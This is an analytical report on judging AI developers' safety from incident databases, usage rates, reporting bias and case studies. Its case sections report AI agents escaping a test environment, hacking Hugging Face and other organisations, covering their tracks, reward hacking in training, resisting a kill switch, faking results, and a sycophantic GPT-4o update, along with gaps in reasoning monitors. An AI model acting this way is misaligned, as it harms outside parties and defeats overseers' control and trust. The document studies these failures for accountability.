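The main problem is that people used AI much more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. If the risk per message and the chance of an incident being reported had stayed the same, ChatGPT's recorded incidents should have grown almost sixfold too. A 55% rise in all recorded incidents is therefore compatible with a large fall in risk per use, or with no fall if journalists and volunteer editors couldn't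 keep up with the incidents.

The mix of incidents has also changed. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to MIT, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. An increase in deepfake scams depends both on how many criminals have discovered the tools and on how carefully developers built them.

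The AIID also keeps updating its yearly totals, including those for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The most recent year's total can therefore be too low until late incidents are added.

### Naming the developer

The AIID has separate fields for the developer, who built or supplied the AI system, and the deployer, who chose to use it in that incident. In our example, the chatbot company is the developer, and the lawyer or his firm is the deployer. Atherton and McGregor stress that being named in either field doesn't imply fault.

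In an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer was unknown in almost half of reported incidents. Deepfakes probably explain much of this, since the person who makes a fake video for a scam rarely says which tool they used. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with neither a known developer nor a known deployer mostly involved deepfakes.

Among the developers that MIT could identify, OpenAI came first with 14% of incidents and Meta second with 10%. MIT's wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all incidents or only of those involving the ten most often named developers. The incidents with no identified developer could also change these shares greatly. If reports named OpenAI in 14 of 100 incidents and no developer in 48, OpenAI's true total could be anything from 14 to 62. We can't ignore the unknown cases, because they include far more deepfakes than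 the known ones and so will overrepresent developers of image, video and voice tools.

OpenAI's lead in recorded incidents is weak evidence that it is careless, because these are counts rather than rates. MIT notes that OpenAI's incidents rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Incidents are also hard to attribute because many AI products have two developers. A start-up may build a legal research tool on a large lab's model. If the tool invents a case, news reports may name only the start-up. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer a developer from corporate relationships, which is sensible because a wrong guess would be worse than a gap. But Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, so many incidents at other companies must involve a large lab's model that goes unnamed. Developers that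 sell mainly to other businesses will therefore look safer than those with a famous chatbot. So, probably, will developers that release their model weights, since anyone can run such a model under a different name.

Anyone who matches incidents to other company data, such as securities filings, inherits these errors.

Knowing who built a system doesn't establish who was to blame for an incident. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to establish this for incidents at work. They use "developers" to mean the individual engineers who design AI systems, rather than the companies. They used GPT-5 to pick out 286 workplace incidents from the AIID, and asked 202 workers and 197 engineers what an AI system should be like for particular tasks, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative.

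The researchers blamed a mismatch for an incident if the system had the opposite trait from the one workers wanted and the incident would probably not have happened otherwise. This was true of about 83% of the incidents that they could match to a task in the survey. They then checked what the engineers had said. If engineers preferred the trait that had caused the trouble, the researchers attributed the mismatch to developers. They did so in 74% of cases. (Their flow chart gives 293 of 378 instances, which is 78%, so the lower figure presumably uses a different base.)

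In our example, lawyers want a practical system and the chatbot was too imaginative. If the engineers in the survey liked imaginative systems for legal work, this method would attribute the mismatch to developers. But those engineers may not have worked on that chatbot, and the researchers had no evidence about how its designers made their decisions. The method also ignores whether the lawyer should have checked the citations. The 74% is a useful measure of how often engineers and workers disagree about design in areas where something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show that developers were at fault in three quarters of workplace incidents.

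### Scoring severity

The MIT tracker scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on several types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently scored ten incidents on ten types of harm. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31, which is usually labelled "fair".

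The researchers then had the two reviewers resolve their disagreements and compared eight language models' scores with the agreed scores. Several models matched the agreed scores at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other. This supports using a model, since it is much faster and apparently no worse. But the reviewers' agreement with each other is a low standard, and ten incidents are too few to show whether the models' scores are biased for or against particular developers. Some models also gave different answers when they scored the same incident again. The most consistent model repeated its classifications 94% of the time and the least consistent 69%.

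Part of the problem is that the reviewers could use only the reports in the database. An early news story may leave out how badly someone was hurt or how much money they lost, and reviewers will fill such gaps differently.

Expected harm depends on average severity, but an average of severity scores from 1 to 5 has no clear meaning, even if every score is accurate. A developer with one negligible and one catastrophic incident averages 3, and so does a developer with two moderate ones. If a catastrophic incident does thousands of times as much damage as a moderate one, the first developer has caused far more harm. It would be better to estimate deaths, injuries and financial losses directly, or at least to compare the number of incidents in the top categories.

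### Measuring exposure

Road safety researchers divide deaths by the number of miles people drive. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar rate for AI. Their incident index combines four series: AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, and enforcement figures, such as banned accounts, from OpenAI and from Anthropic. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which gets double weight. They set each index to 1 in 2023.

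By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by about 80%.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their data. They have only three yearly data points, and some of the series have no data for 2023. The incident index mixes real harms with near misses, allegations and harms that a company prevented. It rises when a developer bans more scammers, even though this may make the product safer. The usage index is also flawed because newer models process much more text to answer the same question, and Google's figures include the AI in its search engine.

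To test the result, they recalculated the ratio, leaving out one or two series at a time. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out the AIID and the lawsuits and relied only on company figures, which are patchy for 2023, so it is weak evidence. But this test can't detect a bias that also affects the remaining series. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. If the chance that an incident reaches any of the series had halved between 2023 and 2025, the true rate would have fallen to 39% of its old level instead of 20%. If the chance had dropped to a fifth, the true rate would not have fallen at all.

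The only comparison they could make within a single company showed a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This may understate the improvement, because OpenAI could have become better at catching violations. Even so, the size of the estimated fall depends heavily on the choice of data.

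Some of the study's authors also have a commercial interest in its findings. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the calculation, and his co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Apart from him, the listed authors don't necessarily agree with every claim. Insurers benefit if customers think AI is dangerous enough to need insurance but safe enough to insure. The study's claim that the worst incidents are becoming more severe supports the first belief, and a falling incident rate supports the second. AI developers would also welcome a falling rate. These interests don't make the calculation wrong, and others can check its sources and assumptions, but I would want an independent group to repeat it before relying on the 80% figure.

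The larger limitation for this report is that the result covers the whole industry. Comparing developers requires each one's exposure in the same units, which the public figures don't provide. The usage index, for example, uses monthly users for Gemini and weekly users for ChatGPT. That is acceptable for measuring growth, but someone who uses a chatbot once a month is counted in the monthly figure and usually not in the weekly one. Even identical units can mislead, because an hour in which an agent changes a company's files carries more risk than an hour of brainstorming.

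### Reporting bias

Good exposure data would still leave the problem of incidents that nobody reports. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × chance of being reported.

In an invented example, developers A and B each have 100 million hours of use in a year. A's systems cause 2 incidents per million hours and B's cause 4. A publishes what it finds, has staff who talk to journalists, and makes it easy for users to complain, so 60% of its incidents become public, compared with 20% of B's.

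| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million hours) | 100 | 100 |
| True rate (per million hours) | 2 | 4 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of being reported | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Recorded incidents | 120 | 80 |

B causes twice as many incidents as A, but the database makes A look 50% worse.

If B grows to 200 million hours and nothing else changes, it has 800 actual incidents and 160 recorded ones. A, with 120 recorded incidents, looks safer again. This ranking is correct, but only because B is bigger. A careful researcher who divides by exposure will find 1.2 recorded incidents per million hours for A and 0.8 for B, and will wrongly conclude that B is safer.

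A's true rate is half of B's, but its incidents are three times as likely to become public, so A's recorded rate is higher. A would have the lower recorded rate only if its incidents were less than twice as likely as B's to become public. Ranking the two correctly requires at least a rough estimate of both reporting chances, and nobody has measured these for real developers.

AI developers probably differ in how much they disclose about incidents. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published reports on how people had misused their models, but it found no such reports for Meta's frontier models or from xAI. The same amount of misuse would therefore have left more public evidence at Anthropic and OpenAI. Hospitals have a similar problem, since a high rate of reported errors may mean that staff feel safe reporting them.

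The bias can also work against B. If B is famous or its founder is controversial, journalists may report minor failures that they would ignore at A. So we can't assume that developers with good safety practices look worse than they are.

One partial solution is to compare only incidents that are hard to hide, such as deaths or large outages. These should usually be reported, whichever developer is responsible. But they are rare, so luck affects the ranking more, and a developer's record on severe incidents may not be a good guide to its record on ordinary ones. Even a death may go unrecorded if nobody connects it to an AI system.

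The number of unrecorded incidents could also be estimated with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If incidents entered two databases independently, a small overlap would suggest that both were missing many. But AI incident databases aren't independent, because they rely on much of the same news coverage. They would overlap even if most incidents went unreported, so the method would make reporting look more complete than it is.

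### What developers must report

Mandatory reporting could reduce this bias by making disclosure less dependent on a company's openness. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers the deception of developers discussed earlier, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition.

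Most incidents in the AIID would fall well below this threshold. A false citation or an ordinary deepfake scam wouldn't qualify. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot probably wouldn't either, unless someone could argue that the developer had lost control of the model.

The European Union's rules are broader. Its AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged could therefore count. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The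 reports must include the model's role and the root cause, which would fill two of the biggest gaps in the public databases.

Signatories must also look for incidents in the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a company with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still report fewer incidents than a more attentive competitor.

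It's unclear how ready the companies were for these duties. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI did say that it had formal response plans and that it had withdrawn a model when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Chinese developers already have to report illegal AI-generated content and misuse to the authorities, but those rules mainly concern control of information.

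The public won't see most of these reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the information, so readers won't be able to compare developers. The EU code requires companies to send their reports to the authorities but not to publish them. Unlike outside researchers, regulators will know which developer each report came from, but they would also need each developer's usage figures to calculate incident rates.

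## What incident investigations and departing staff say about causes

Explaining why a particular incident happened requires finding out who inside the company knew about the problem, what they decided and why. Even an accurate incident rate wouldn't include this information. Companies and outside investigators have published accounts of a few incidents, and people who worked on safety have described, usually after leaving, how their employers made decisions.

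### An update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A week after the rollout, OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

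OpenAI had done its usual checks. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, experts talked to it, and a small number of users tried it. The company also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. The automated results were good and the users liked the model. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

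Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI went with the numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Going by Zohar and Luria's work, this is close to the kind of evidence we should look for, since it records a dispute and who won it. But the testers hadn't warned that the model was sycophantic. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and a careful company might well launch a model despite a complaint like that. The lack of a test for a risk that staff had already discussed is harder to excuse.

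Part of the cause was technical. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Any developer that trains its models on user approval could make the same mistake, whatever its culture.

A system card probably wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI publishes them for big launches and expected this update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance. Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to publish the known limitations of small updates too. These rules are sensible, but they won't really be tested until a few testers are again uneasy about a model that users love.

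### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model the company never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

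Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The dates below come from the company's account and from reports by Axios, CyberScoop and Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices, but the significance doesn't reach the leaders who handle the July outage |
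| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails | The security team opens an incident and rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Testing resumes | Staff don't yet understand the wider problem |
| 11–13 July | The main attack on Hugging Face takes place | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer |
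| 19–20 July | A second security alert | Staff investigate and connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The company begins to tighten its controls |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, a day after discovering it, but took a week to discover it. By then the victim, Hugging Face, had already found and announced the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

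OpenAI's internal team noticed the problem in May, but the information didn't reach the people with the authority to act. This resembles NASA's failure before the Challenger disaster. It can't be detected by counting staff, because OpenAI had people in both roles.

OpenAI also had monitors that could have helped. They check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but "current" means late August, and by then its researchers had used what they learned from the incident to improve a monitor for their investigation. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff had an alert and let the test continue.

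The test environment also lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because the company wanted to find out what its models could do. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A single grade for the whole company would hide this difference. Zohar and Luria similarly found that safety climate varies between work groups, but here the difference is in the safeguards rather than in what staff believe.

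Training also had problems. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some got rewards for solving tasks in unintended ways. Better communication between teams might have limited the damage, but the model would still have learned the wrong behavior.

OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a test. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they need a reason to continue. The company also made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its stronger models use tools, and it paused some training. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* mentions a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, so these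 measures either came too late or were not enough to prevent further trouble.

### Who investigated

OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the breach independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including the agents' raw reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they note.

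The investigators had unusually good access to the agents' behaviour, but not to the company's. The period they investigated began after the internal team's observations in May and ended before the week in which OpenAI failed to notice that it had attacked another company. Almost everything we know about those organisational failures therefore comes from OpenAI.

I find the company's account fairly credible on these points, because the facts are embarrassing and it could have left them out. But a company can be truthful and still choose which facts to publish. Forlini points out that OpenAI didn't include the instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report was more technical. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. They may have been under pressure to finish it, which would be a problem with safety culture, or they may have had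 a reasonable explanation for the alert, which might not be.

According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access would help explain why a model misbehaved. Investigators would also have to interview staff and read internal messages, as accident investigators do in other industries, to explain why the company didn't stop it.

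### Similar incidents at other developers

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had tests go wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reported that Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

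The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted other developers to check their old tests. If so, the announcements clustered in the summer of 2026 partly because the companies checked then, and not only because of when the incidents happened. Anthropic's incidents began before the main attack on Hugging Face but became public afterwards.

Disclosure can be slow even at a developer that publishes a lot. OpenAI agents probed US government websites over the summer, and the company disclosed it in late September, according to the Associated Press. For part of that time, nobody at OpenAI may have known. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* cites a security firm's finding that the agents had covered their tracks, which would have made them harder to notice.

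Some of the causes were specific to OpenAI, which decided to launch GPT-4o despite the testers' doubts and to let the test continue on 27 June. Other causes were common to several developers. They all wanted to measure how well their models could hack, so they gave capable agents difficult targets and sometimes weaker safeguards. A mistake in isolating the test environment could then lead to an attack on a real company.

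Developers can also share a contractor. The incidents at Meta and Google both involved Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models. OpenAI has said that other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face breach, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. If a contractor made one mistake in a test environment it used for four developers, and each of their models got out, a database would record four incidents at four companies. But the incidents would have one cause, and we would learn very little from them about how the companies' cultures differ. The developers would still share some of the blame, because they chose the contractor and could have checked its work.

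Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a good safety practice, but a developer that never tests its models' hacking skills can't have an accident during such a test. It may therefore look safer than one that runs these tests, even though it leaves its customers to find out what the model can do.

The best-known incidents at xAI, by contrast, were failures of a product in public use, so outsiders could see the harm without the company's help. Its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025 and sexualised images in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute found no visible evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But GPT-4o became sycophantic at a company that had expert testers and safety tests that could block a launch, so we can't tell from the two cases how much a safety team helps. xAI's safety framework also leaves open who decides on deployment, which makes it hard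 even to identify whose decision an investigator should examine.

### What departing staff have said

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that the company's priorities had changed. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time, and his team was "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into the rest of its research.

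Leike wasn't the only one to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. The loss of nearly half a team is stronger evidence than one manager's unhappiness, but Kokotajlo didn't give each person's reasons. He thought they shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for what it was building.

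Kokotajlo also said that he gave up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. Giving up money to speak makes his testimony more believable. It also suggests that other former employees may have stayed silent to keep their equity.

Testimony from Anthropic is vaguer. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no example of a decision that went the wrong way, so nobody can check the claim or connect it to an incident. Tech Brew (2026) also acknowledges, in its article on that winter's departures, that people leave technology companies all the time.

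David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more concrete. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, he wrote that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague who had worked on making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI developers to work more like those industries, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

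Robinson described the need as new, because the systems had become much more dangerous in the previous six months. Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's "mission alignment" team and left the company earlier in the year, agreed with the core of the criticism and thought that practices that were adequate for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. If they are right, a developer's incident rate could rise even if its culture stays the same.

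OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was unreliable, which supports that claim, but it could still be rushing other models.

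### Learning by releasing

Much of this dispute is about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's policy of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. Robinson thinks "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, The Indian Express).

The case for iterative deployment is that some problems appear only when many people use a system. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI admitted that its tests would never catch everything and said that real use helps it find subtle changes in a model's behaviour. Releasing models gradually also gives everyone practice with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon called the policy a massive success and argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, we learned that through iterative deployment.

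Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI, regrets helping to spread the idea. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with flaws the developer already knows about, because this speeds up the release without teaching anyone anything new.

The GPT-4o update shows both that public release can reveal problems and that warnings before release deserve follow-up. A few days of public use revealed the problem clearly, and OpenAI reversed the change before the end of the month. But testers had already been uneasy about the model, and with another week or two of work, OpenAI might have found the problem before millions of people used it.

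The Hugging Face attack fits the policy less well. The model most responsible wasn't on sale, so customers had no part in discovering the problem. The attack also harmed a company that hadn't agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in a day, but it couldn't take back the data its agents had copied. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn when errors are small and reversible, but is much harder to defend when one error can do lasting damage to outsiders.

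### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They say OpenAI gave them different reasons, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Korbak said managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's managers cited her access to an executive's email, which she says she had for recruiting and had asked the company to remove.

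Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of details a news site had published about the design of Astra, its latest model. The company's investigators asked to see the researchers' private messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the breach, and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages. Korbak called this normal security practice. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the messaging app, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to the site.

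The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and other developers protect theirs too. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, it told those employees not to share model architectures with METR. But OpenAI would also have a strong reason to hide a retaliatory dismissal, and it hasn't published details that would let outsiders check its account.

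The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff may matter more for safety culture than the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties, while OpenAI says it encourages internal discussion. Anonymous staff surveys from before and after the dismissals would be much better evidence than either statement.

The earlier climate was probably not uniformly bad. On 11 September, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. If his account is right, this makes the later change more worrying. It also shows why one employee's impression at one moment is a poor measure of a company's culture.

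The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, asking the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in and to preserve its ability to read how models reason, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The dismissals came more than two months after the Hugging Face breach, so they can't explain it, but they could make the next breach harder to catch if staff become slower to report what they see.

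### Which warnings came first

A warning is better evidence about the cause of an incident if it was given before the incident, and better still if it was specific enough that events could have proved it wrong.

| Who noticed or warned | When | What about | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI's priorities | 11 months before the GPT-4o update, 26 before the Hugging Face breach |
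| GPT-4o testers | April 2025 | The model felt slightly off | Shortly before launch |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Pressure on values | About two months before the earliest of Anthropic's misconfigured tests |
| OpenAI's internal team | Late May 2026 | Agents' messages and internet access | About six weeks before the Hugging Face breach |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | The race to build powerful AI | After the Hugging Face breach |
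| David Robinson | October 2026 | OpenAI's approach to safety | After the Hugging Face breach |

People doing their ordinary jobs noticed the specific early signs, but the public learned about them only after the harm. The early public warnings were too general to forecast any particular incident. An outsider trying to predict OpenAI's incidents in June 2026 would have known about Leike's complaint from two years before, but not what the internal team had observed two weeks before.

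The incidents partly prompted the later warnings. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, described METR's report on the Hugging Face breach as a moment of shock, and he left within days. Robinson's essay cites the breach and the failed kill switch, so it can't count as a successful prediction of either event, though he may have seen the underlying problems long before, as his job would have allowed.

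Even a departure that came before an incident may mean little, because departures are so common. Gizmodo lists several prominent exits and team closures at OpenAI, including those of May 2024, October 2024, about October 2025 and February 2026. Of the 26 months from June 2024 to July 2026, 20 fall within the six months after one of these four dates. So even if departures and incidents were unrelated, an incident in a randomly chosen month would have had about a 77% chance of coming within six months after a prominent departure. The GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face breach both came within that period.

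Leike's warning could still have been right about OpenAI's general direction. But to treat it as a forecast, we would need to know whether OpenAI later had more incidents for its size than developers whose safety staff stayed. Leike moved to Anthropic, whose models later broke into three organisations. This suggests that recruiting capable people who worry about safety isn't enough to prevent this kind of incident, though it doesn't refute his warning.

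### Why these cases can mislead

Investigators study cases because something went wrong, so they can easily mistake a common practice for a cause. Suppose that three developers each have a serious accident during a hacking test, and that none of them was monitoring its agents' reasoning. If three quarters of all such tests run without monitoring, there is a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) that all three accidents will happen in unmonitored tests even if monitoring makes no difference. The accidents alone are therefore not strong evidence for monitoring. To find out whether monitoring helps, someone also has to count the tests that ended safely, and developers don't publish that number.

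Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In another hypothetical company, a security tool raises 500 alerts a year, of which 5 are serious. Staff who always let the test continue will be right 99% of the time, but an investigator will read mainly about the 5 serious alerts and may wonder how anyone could have missed them. The GPT-4o case has the same problem. OpenAI ignored its testers' unease once and regretted it, but we don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

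Ignoring alerts can still be a mistake when 99% of them are false alarms. If a company gets 500 alerts a year and each pause costs $20,000, pausing after every alert costs $10 million a year. If each of the 5 serious alerts would otherwise lead to $10 million of damage, ignoring them costs $50 million. On these figures, the company should pause every time, even though most of the pauses will be unnecessary. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how often OpenAI's tool gave false alarms and what staff could reasonably have expected to happen if this alert was real.

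Finally, the record covers some developers much better than others. Most of the detailed evidence here concerns OpenAI, which has had serious incidents but has also published long accounts of them and let outsiders examine its agents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, but few of these have been examined as closely. Staff testimony has a similar gap, since a developer with no safety team has no safety staff who could resign in protest.

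## Comparing developers' practices with their incident records

Investigations of single incidents can suggest causes, but finding out whether developers with better practices have fewer incidents requires comparing many developers. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI developers' safety staffing, release documentation or pledges predict their incidents. Several research teams have compared company documents with incident records, though, and some came fairly close to such a test.

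### The nearest studies

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about their main risks and can be liable for misleading them. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used a language model to sort both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings made before and after the event, so they could check when the company disclosed that type of risk.

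| When the company disclosed this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. They had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclosed more about system failures because they disclose what might cost them money.

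These figures do not show whether warnings in filings predict incidents, even though the warnings came first, because every case in the matched data is an incident. A test of prediction would also need the warnings that no incident followed. Suppose 200 companies warn investors about chatbot errors and 20 of them have such an incident, while 100 companies give no warning and 10 have one. Two thirds of the incidents follow a warning, but the chance of an incident is 10% in both groups, so in this example a warning does not help predict an incident.

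Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents and Meta before 41%, but this difference doesn't show that Tesla's cars are safer than Meta's products. In its filings, Tesla warned early on about crashes involving its driver-assistance features, and it then had many such crashes, so the filings were accurate.

The study also shows that how incidents are dated can affect the results. When the researchers knew both the date a harm began and the date a database recorded it, the median gap was 117 days. When they used the database's date for every incident, 106 more incidents appeared to follow a disclosure, because the company had made a new filing between the two dates.

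The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and this is its largest gap for our purposes. OpenAI had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

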